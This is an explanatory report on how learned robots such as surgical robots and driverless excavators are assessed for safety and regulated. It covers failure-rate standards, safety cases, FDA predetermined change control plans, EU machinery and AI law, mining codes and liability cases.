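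This sequence is hard to apply to a robot that is updated often. According to *A life-cycle approach to digital health technology assessment*, the Development stage should show that a device performs stably, which is difficult if its policy changes every month. The IDEAL Collaboration's *The IDEAL Robotics Colloquium* (2024) concludes that robots containing AI will need continuous evaluation. Reaching a stage also does not guarantee a particular amount of evidence. *From scanner to scalpel*, which adapts IDEAL to medical AI, advises against judging a system's maturity by a fixed number of patients, because the variety of patients and hospitals matters too.

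### Failure targets for machinery

Makers of industrial machinery already work to numerical failure targets. A safety function is something a control system does to keep a risk acceptably low, such as stopping an excavator when somebody presses the emergency button. Functional safety is the discipline of making such functions reliable. Its general standard, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). ISO 13849, which covers machinery, defines five performance levels, from a to e. Both standards limit dangerous failures per hour for functions in frequent or continuous use.

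| Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849 | Failure-free hours needed to show the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> | No level | a | 30,000 |
| 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> | SIL 1 | b and c | 300,000 |
| 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> | SIL 2 | d | 3 million |
| 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup> | SIL 3 | e | 30 million |
| 10<sup>−9</sup> to 10<sup>−8</sup> | SIL 4 | No level | 300 million |

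The last column applies the 3/*q* approximation at 95% confidence. A hundred excavators working 12 hours every day would take almost seven years to reach three million hours. Engineers avoid the wait by calculating the failure rate from those of individual parts, such as relays and valves, which manufacturers know roughly. They can also add a second channel that takes over if the first one breaks. Design mistakes, including software bugs, have no known rate, so the standards require careful methods of specifying, reviewing and testing the design.

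A person detector based on machine learning fits this scheme badly. The usual calculation covers a breakdown of its computer, but the detector can also miss a worker crouching in dust while every component is working. A code review won't find the problem because no line of code is wrong, and a second copy of the detector would miss the same worker.

The car industry has tried to fill this gap. Salako and Muhammad explain that its functional safety standard, ISO 26262, concentrates on faults, while ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but not well enough. A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both to AI. Converting the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into an error rate for the AI component may be the hardest step, and *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already done it.

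Work that applies beyond cars is at an earlier stage. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI-controlled machine (as in the Simplex design), and the use of AI to design safety functions. ISO/IEC is also preparing a technical specification, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The examples part was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

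### A safety case for one component

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, helps developers build a safety case for a single learned component. Developers set the scope and requirements, then justify the data, training, tests and how they install the model. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) notes that under AMLAS, a component's safety case is meaningful only in the context of the whole system and its surroundings.

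A hypothetical driverless excavator has a camera-based person detector and a written rule that stops the machine when somebody comes too close. Its bucket reaches 9 metres, and it stops within 1.5 seconds of detecting a person. With the same walking speed and one-metre allowance as in the loader example, the camera system must detect people by the time they are 12.4 metres away, rounded up to 13 for safety.

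Suppose people enter this zone 5,000 times a year, and the contractor will accept one undetected entry per machine every 100 years. That allows one miss in 500,000 entries. Showing that the camera alone meets this limit would take about 1.5 million test entries without a miss. If a separate lidar system catches 99% of the people the camera misses, the camera can miss one in 5,000, and about 15,000 test entries without a miss would be enough.

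| Part of the argument | For the person detector |
|---|---|
| Claim | In daylight, without heavy rain or snow, it detects people on foot in time for the excavator to stop |
| Requirement | It misses no more than one entry in 5,000, including people who are crouching or partly hidden |
| Data | Images from many sites, with some sites reserved for the final test and a list of scarce situations |
| Test | 15,000 varied entries without a miss, and further trials on the excavator itself |
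| Remaining doubt | Real entries may differ from the tests, and dust may blind the camera and the lidar together |

The test has to count entries rather than images, because a detector might find people in 99.9% of images but miss one crouching worker in every image of that worker. Likewise, 15,000 video frames of one volunteer walking past amount to little more than a single trial. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes linking a model's scores to the safety of the whole system as a key goal of safety arguments. It also mentions tests that alter images in ways that don't impair human vision. For example, engineers could dim the excavator's images and check that the detector still finds everyone a person can see.

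Dust could invalidate the argument, because the calculation assumed that the lidar catches 99% of the camera's misses whatever their cause. If dust blinded both sensors during one entry in 50,000, the total rate of undetected entries would be 11 times the target, or about one every nine years per machine. Testing in clean air would not reveal this problem, even with 15,000 tests.

### Do safety cases encourage confirmation bias?

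Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that people who are asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. A well-known example is the British Nimrod military aircraft that crashed in 2006, killing 14 people. An official review found that its safety case had missed the fire risk and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Developers of learned components face a similar temptation, because they choose the test sites and can easily dismiss a failure as unrealistic.

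Supporters reply that a good safety case must include the reasons it might be wrong, which they call defeaters. Salako and Muhammad cite Assurance 2.0, an approach that makes defeaters an explicit part of the argument. For the excavator, "dust blinds both sensors" is a defeater. The developer could answer it by testing both sensors in dust, or by adding a rule that stops the machine when the lidar signal deteriorates. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) reports that some researchers have used large language models to generate defeaters, which may raise doubts the developers overlooked.

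This reply is only partly convincing, because a team that believes its machine is safe may list only the defeaters it can answer. Reviewers who gain nothing from approval and can see every failed test are probably a better safeguard. Unlike a success rate alone, a written argument at least gives them specific assumptions to challenge.

### Safer than whom?

The amount of evidence required can change more than tenfold depending on which surgeons' injury rate the robot is compared with. Burns and colleagues pooled 31 studies covering 6.5 million gallbladder removals and found 18,259 bile duct injuries, a rate of about 0.28%. A British study of 572,000 operations found a rate of 0.09%, while a Swedish study of 50,000 found 1.46%. Much of the gap presumably comes from definitions, since the British figure counts only injuries that needed reconstruction. A robot would need 3,328 operations without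 a bile duct injury to show that it beat the British rate, but only 204 to beat the Swedish one. The robot's injuries must therefore be counted the same way as the surgeons'.

A developer could also compare a learned policy with surgeons steering the same type of robot. Mullens and colleagues found injuries in 0.72% of robot-assisted operations, about three times the rate in ordinary keyhole surgery, and the ratio was almost the same in low-, medium- and high-risk patients. Showing that the policy's injury rate is below 0.72% would take only 415 operations without an injury. A policy that injured 0.5% of patients would be an improvement by that standard, but its injury rate would still be more than twice that of ordinary keyhole surgery.

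The 0.72% may also be due more to inexperience than to robots. In *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy*, which covers American operations from 2010 to 2019, 87% of the surgeons had done fewer than ten robotic operations. The study estimates that they would need 300 to 450 operations to match the keyhole injury rate. *Robotic Cholecystectomy* reports major injuries in no more than 0.1% of operations by experienced users. These studies did not assign patients to a method at random, so differences between the patients may explain part of the gap.

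The fairest comparison for a particular patient is with the care that patient would otherwise get. A robot that outperforms the average surgeon benefits someone whose local surgeon is average, but not someone who could have had an expert. Requiring the robot to outperform the best surgeon would deny the first patient that benefit. It would still be reasonable to require the robot to do no worse than the available surgeons in difficult cases, such as patients with unusual anatomy, because a good average can hide bad results in a small group.

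The most demanding comparison is with a person who uses the same technology. The excavator's person detector could also sound an alarm in a crewed cab. Suppose an operator misses one person in 1,000 and the detector misses one in 5,000. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss the same person only once in five million entries. Removing the operator would make people on foot much less safe, even though the detector misses fewer people than the operator does. In practice, the combined figure would be worse, because dust hides people from both and operators may look around less once they trust the alarm. A contractor could measure how much worse by staging the same entries with a dummy around crewed excavators with the alarm fitted.

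## Which rules cover a machine that changes after approval?

A regulator approves a machine on evidence about one version of it, so once the maker retrains the model, the machine in use is no longer the one the regulator assessed. Requiring a new approval for every retraining could leave hospitals and mines using machines with a known fault for months. But if retraining never required approval, a maker could win approval for a cautious machine and then change it into a very different one.

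Under one compromise, the maker describes future changes and the tests each must pass, and the regulator approves this plan in advance. American medical regulators have developed this approach in the most detail, and the European Union has adopted a similar one. Rules for mines and building sites leave more of the decision to makers and site operators.

### How a surgical robot gets cleared

Most surgical robots reach the American market through 510(k) clearance. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. Both devices must have the same intended use, but their technology may differ as long as the differences don't raise different questions of safety or effectiveness.

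A new kind of device with low to moderate risk can go through the De Novo process instead. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route. Guzman and colleagues report that Moon Surgical's Maestro, whose AI software controls the camera, was cleared by equivalence, while the Versius surgical robot went through De Novo. They note that premarket approval is rare for AI surgical tools.

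After clearance, the maker needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for any major change in intended use. Retraining a model that locates the bile duct for a surgical robot could easily meet the first condition.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

In December 2022, Congress created an exception. A maker can include a predetermined change control plan in its submission, and if the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the maker can carry out the listed changes without another submission. The FDA explained what it expects in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The FDA's August 2025 edition keeps the same three parts:

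- A description of each planned change. It specifies whether staff or software will make the change, whether every device will get it, and how often updates are likely.
- A protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result and delivering the update.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The FDA recommends that a plan for changes after approval contain a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. The device must keep its intended use, so the plan can't allow a camera assistant to become a robot that cuts.

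Test data must be separate from training data and should generally come from different sites. The maker compares each new version with both the original and the previous version. Without the comparison to the original, small losses could add up. If each update were allowed to be one percentage point less accurate than the last, five updates could lower accuracy by five points without any of them failing the comparison.

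To get a new device cleared as equivalent to an existing one (the predicate), its maker must compare it with the version of the predicate that the FDA reviewed, before any changes under the predicate's plan. Otherwise, the FDA could clear a device for resembling a version it had never examined. An updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

The guidance isn't binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a maker departs from its plan, the FDA can generally treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, and may seize it or seek an injunction. The 2025 edition of the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

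The guidance also covers online learning. The FDA says it will consider plans for automatic updates and suggests that makers set boundaries on them. An online-learning surgical robot could therefore be approved in principle, but its maker would have to convince the FDA that the boundaries and automatic tests were good enough.

### An update to tissue recognition

A hypothetical surgeon-steered robot marks the main bile duct on the screen and prevents the scissors from closing near it. Its maker plans to retrain the recognition model every year on new videos. The FDA's six worked examples indicate how the agency would probably treat this device, although none of them involves a surgical robot.

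Suppose the original model marked the wrong tube in 20 of 1,000 recorded operations, or 2%. Under the plan, the maker may release a retrained model only after showing with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 2%. The retrained model can make at most 12 errors on 1,000 new recordings, because a model whose true error rate was still 2% would make 12 or fewer errors about 4% of the time, but 13 or fewer about 6% of the time.

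The team would have to test the new model on a robot as well as on recordings, because the model also controls when the scissors stop. Where software drives hardware, the FDA wants the maker to test the effect on the hardware too. The team would check, for example, that a larger network doesn't delay the stop.

If the model fails the test, the maker must record the failure and hold back the update. The maker may repeat the test only if the cause of the failure has nothing to do with the plan. Without this limit, the maker could keep retesting, and a model with a 4% chance of passing by luck would have about a one-in-three chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

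Now suppose the retrained model makes only ten errors, but five of them are among 30 patients with unusual anatomy, a group in which the old model made two. The FDA asks how the maker will detect changes in subgroups. But if the plan limits only the average error rate, the update passes, so reviewers need to notice the missing subgroup limit before they authorise the plan.

| Proposed change | Likely treatment |
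|---|---|
| Retrain on more videos of the same operation, and pass the planned tests | Release under the plan |
| Support another endoscope that meets specifications in the plan | Release under the plan if the tests pass |
| Do the planned retraining, but have experts label the test images by a different method | New submission |
| Recognise structures in a different operation | New submission |
| Let the robot cut the duct by itself | New submission |

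The third row follows the FDA's example of software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer made a planned change but tested it against a different standard for correct answers than the one in its plan. It had to make a new submission because the authorisation covers the tests as well as the change.

### What the FDA published in 2026

By early December 2026, the FDA had not issued final guidance specifically for robots that operate by themselves. In September it published a 50-page draft on what makers of surgical robots should submit. Kelly (2026) reports in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* that the draft covers topics including delays, instrument control, software, clinical data and training. Fornell (2026) reports in *FDA shares draft guidance for cardiovascular surgical robots* that it applies to all types of robotic systems, including those for heart procedures.

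Industry and patient groups want the FDA to limit the draft's cybersecurity requirements and address questions about animal testing and simulation, according to *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The FDA's answers about testing on animals and in simulation will matter a great deal for learned policies, because almost all the evidence about these policies comes from animals, simulators and test benches.

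The FDA wants to finalise the draft during the fiscal year that began in October 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). It has the same goal for a January 2025 draft on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life.

In August, the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper, which sets no policy, proposes judging a device by its clinical significance and autonomy, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA asked whether systems that take several steps by themselves, with fewer chances for human review, need extra oversight. The same question applies to a robot that performs a 17-step procedure.

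Applied Clinical Trials (2026) also reports from the paper that if a device runs on another company's general-purpose model, that company may change the model without any decision by the device maker. This could happen to a surgical robot built on a bought-in vision-language-action model. The maker could avoid the problem by running its own fixed copy, but would then have to arrange for safety fixes.

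The FDA scheduled a workshop for 2 and 3 December 2026 on *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), which also covers robots that surgeons control remotely. The agency has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*. Under an executive order, the FDA is replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which affects searches for its newer documents.

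### Europe's two laws

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and covers machines such as excavators and loaders. Makers can assess most machines themselves. But an independent body must assess a safety component or built-in system that performs a safety function and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning.

A camera system that stops an excavator when it detects a person performs a safety function. A learned digging policy may not perform one if a separate system reliably keeps people safe. The regulation therefore gives makers a reason to keep the learned policy separate from the safety system, as in the Simplex design. The regulation is less clear about whether "self-evolving" includes a detector that a company trains and then freezes, because such a detector is a product of machine learning but doesn't evolve in use.

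The control system of a self-evolving machine must keep it within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The maker's risk assessment must cover foreseeable changes in the machine's behaviour. Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety decisions, and this data must be kept for a year. The machine must also keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload.

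Someone other than the maker can also take on the maker's legal duties by substantially modifying a machine. A physical or digital change is substantial if the maker did not plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it requires significant new protective measures. A contractor who fits a self-driving kit to an ordinary excavator could take on these duties.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent assessment. Surgical robots with AI will usually qualify. Providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, justify their data, keep technical records, enable logging and design the system so that people can oversee it. If the system keeps learning, they must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into its training. A hospital that uses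 the system must assign competent people to oversee it and retain the logs it controls for at least six months.

The Act treats changes much as the FDA does. A substantial modification needs a new assessment, but a change to a continuously learning system doesn't count as substantial if the provider defined and documented it at the first assessment.

These duties were originally due to apply to machinery and medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as 2 August 2028, and EU legislators appear to have settled on that date in 2026. They also debated moving the AI requirements for machinery into the Machinery Regulation, and the Commission proposed a comparable change for medical devices in December 2025. An excavator and a surgical robot may end up under different provisions, so makers should check the current consolidated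 text.

### Mines and building sites

ISO 17757 is the main international standard for driverless heavy machines. Its 2019 edition covers autonomous and semi-autonomous machines in earthmoving and mining, along with the positioning, communication, mapping and supervision systems they depend on. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

At about the same time, a working group of mine operators, equipment makers and officials wrote the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015). The group held a joint workshop with ISO's committee to keep the two documents consistent. The Western Australian document is a code of practice, so a mine may use another method that is at least as safe. But a court can use the code as evidence of what was known about a hazard, and an inspector can refer to it when ordering a mine to make improvements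 or stop work.

The code divides responsibility between "system builders" and "system operators". Builders should tell the mine about remaining risks and supply the test procedures. Operators should train everyone on site, investigate incidents and seek advice if somebody modifies a component after the system enters service. The target is safety at least as good as a crewed mine could reasonably achieve, even if communications fail.

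Under the code, a mine approves each design or configuration change before making it, then reviews and tests the result. Staff keep a log of changes, and test results should be traceable to a software version. The same procedure would work for a retrained model, but the code was written before learned digging policies reached building sites, and it doesn't specify how much testing a new model needs. A mine could therefore follow the procedure and still approve an update after too few tests.

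A company that introduced driverless machines at an existing mine also had to submit an addendum to its project management plan. The state has since replaced the law behind that requirement with the Work Health and Safety Act 2020 and new mining regulations, which took effect in March 2022. Mine operators must therefore read the code alongside the newer duties. The code also excludes remote operations centres, which is a significant gap because driverless trucks depend heavily on their controllers.

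American federal rules are less specific. MSHA, the mine safety agency, has no approval process comparable to FDA clearance for driverless haul trucks at surface mines. Its general rules on equipment, traffic and training still apply, and since July 2024 surface mines have needed a written safety programme for mobile equipment. OSHA, the workplace regulator, has no specific standard for robots. On construction sites, it relies on rules for earthmoving equipment and on employers' general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards.

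Some older rules were written for machines with drivers. For example, OSHA doesn't allow earthmoving equipment with an obstructed rear view to reverse unless it sounds an alarm or an employee signals that it is safe. A driverless excavator can sound an alarm, but the rule doesn't set a standard for how reliably its cameras must detect somebody behind it.

### What the public can find out

The FDA publishes individual device reports in a searchable database, which let researchers count malfunctions in robotic surgery and journalists find the reports about TruDi. No mine regulator seems to publish anything as comprehensive about driverless machines.

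| Regulator | What it must be told | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | Individual reports, with personal and confidential details removed |
| Western Australia's mine regulator | Under the 2015 code, uncontrolled movements and failures to stop, even without injury | Selected summaries and investigations |
| MSHA | Deaths, injuries and listed types of accident | Accident data and fatality reports, but no separate count for driverless machines |
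| OSHA | Deaths, hospital admissions, amputations and eye losses | Data on severe injuries, but not near misses |

Western Australia's reporting rules suit driverless machines best. According to the Department of Mines and Petroleum, a mine should report a truck that moves without a command or fails to stop on command, but not one that fails to start. A mine may also have to report a near miss with an oncoming vehicle.

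But reporting an incident to a regulator doesn't make it public. The state's summaries of 53 driverless truck incidents are unusually useful, but they stop in May 2021. A later WorkSafe Mines Safety bulletin, *Traffic management and vehicle interaction*, describes four incidents but doesn't identify any as involving a driverless machine. Selected incidents like these don't show how often driverless trucks fail.

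The reporting gap is larger in the United States. A collision between two driverless trucks at a US mine, like the one at Jimblebar in 2019 in which nobody was hurt, would not in itself meet MSHA's definition of a reportable accident. Federal records could therefore miss the kind of event that gives early warning of a fatal one. A short public report on every uncommanded movement and failed stop, with the software version and hours driven, would close much of this gap.

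### Who may be liable

Courts have dealt with robots steered by surgeons and with partly automated cars, but apparently not yet with a robot that injured a patient during surgery or a worker on a driverless site while under the control of a learned policy. Existing law still gives some guidance. A surgeon can be liable for careless treatment, and a hospital for poor training or maintenance. A maker can be liable for a defective product or inadequate warnings, and a site operator for an unsafe workplace.

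*Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017) concerned a surgeon's first unsupervised prostate removal with a da Vinci robot. A jury cleared Intuitive, the robot's maker, but Washington State's Supreme Court ordered a new trial because Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital that bought the robot, as well as the surgeon. By the same reasoning, a maker that changes a robot's behaviour through an update might have to warn both.

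Proving that a robot caused an injury can be difficult. In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* (2009), a da Vinci displayed error messages during a prostate removal, and the team finished without it. A federal court ruled for Intuitive, the robot's maker, because the patient had no expert evidence that a defect had caused his injuries. Proof would be even harder if the robot used a learned model and nobody had kept the version used that day.

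FDA clearance doesn't generally protect a maker from such claims. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court let patients sue over a device cleared as equivalent to an existing one. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court blocked most state-law claims about devices with premarket approval, which involves a much more thorough safety review. Makers of the riskiest robots may therefore have more legal protection than makers of cleared ones.

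Car crash cases show how blame may be divided between a manufacturer and the person supervising the machine. In 2025, a Florida jury assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system, and the driver two-thirds. After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors declined to charge the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. A mine controller or surgeon supervising a robot could take much of the blame, even if the job demanded more vigilance than people can reliably sustain.

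In the United States, workers' compensation usually prevents injured employees from suing their employer, so they may sue the machine's maker or another contractor instead. In Australia, a regulator can prosecute a mine operator for exposing people to danger even if nobody is hurt.

Guzman and colleagues warn that when a device manufacturer and a software developer build a system together, current regulations leave it unclear who is responsible for performance, monitoring and reporting. The TruDi lawsuits already involve a similar dispute, because the company being sued says it only distributed the system.

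The EU's new Product Liability Directive is meant to make some of these claims easier. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. The maker can be liable for a defect caused by an update under its control, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning, and can presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one.

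### Faster updates or fresh review

Companies argue that slow approval can also harm patients. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) warns that a badly calibrated regulatory system could delay useful tools and discourage investment. Guzman and colleagues, writing for a surgeons' society, also expect regulatory bottlenecks if AI-enabled surgical devices lack good change control plans.

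The same surgeons also warn that performance can drift as patients and clinical practice change, and that regulators have given too little direction on how to detect this. They add that a model can improve on technical measures without improving patients' outcomes. Under a change control plan, the maker runs the tests and decides whether the update has passed, so if the plan uses a poor measure, one weak update after another could pass. The FDA also received conflicting advice in the more than 500 comments on its generative AI paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

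Suppose hospitals use a robot for 500 gallbladder removals a month, and an update would prevent one bile duct injury per 1,000 operations. During a five-month review, two or three patients would suffer injuries that the update would have prevented. But if the update instead caused one extra injury per 1,000 operations, hospitals might need years of monitoring to detect the problem. At the 0.23% injury rate for ordinary keyhole surgery, they would expect about 14 injuries a year without the faulty update and 20 with it. Even without the update, they would see 20 or more by chance in roughly one year out of 15.

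Advance approval is easiest to justify when tests before release can detect the likely harm. Testers can use recorded operations to check fairly well whether a model marks the right duct, but not how safely a retrained policy would cut it. A change to a cutting policy should therefore get a new review, including new tests on living tissue.

Releasing an update to a few hospitals first would limit the damage from a mistake, and the FDA asks makers whether they have a plan for returning devices to an earlier version. But a trial release to a tenth of the hospitals would take about ten times as long as a full release to cover the same number of operations. A glaring fault would show up quickly, but a small rise in rare injuries could easily go unnoticed.
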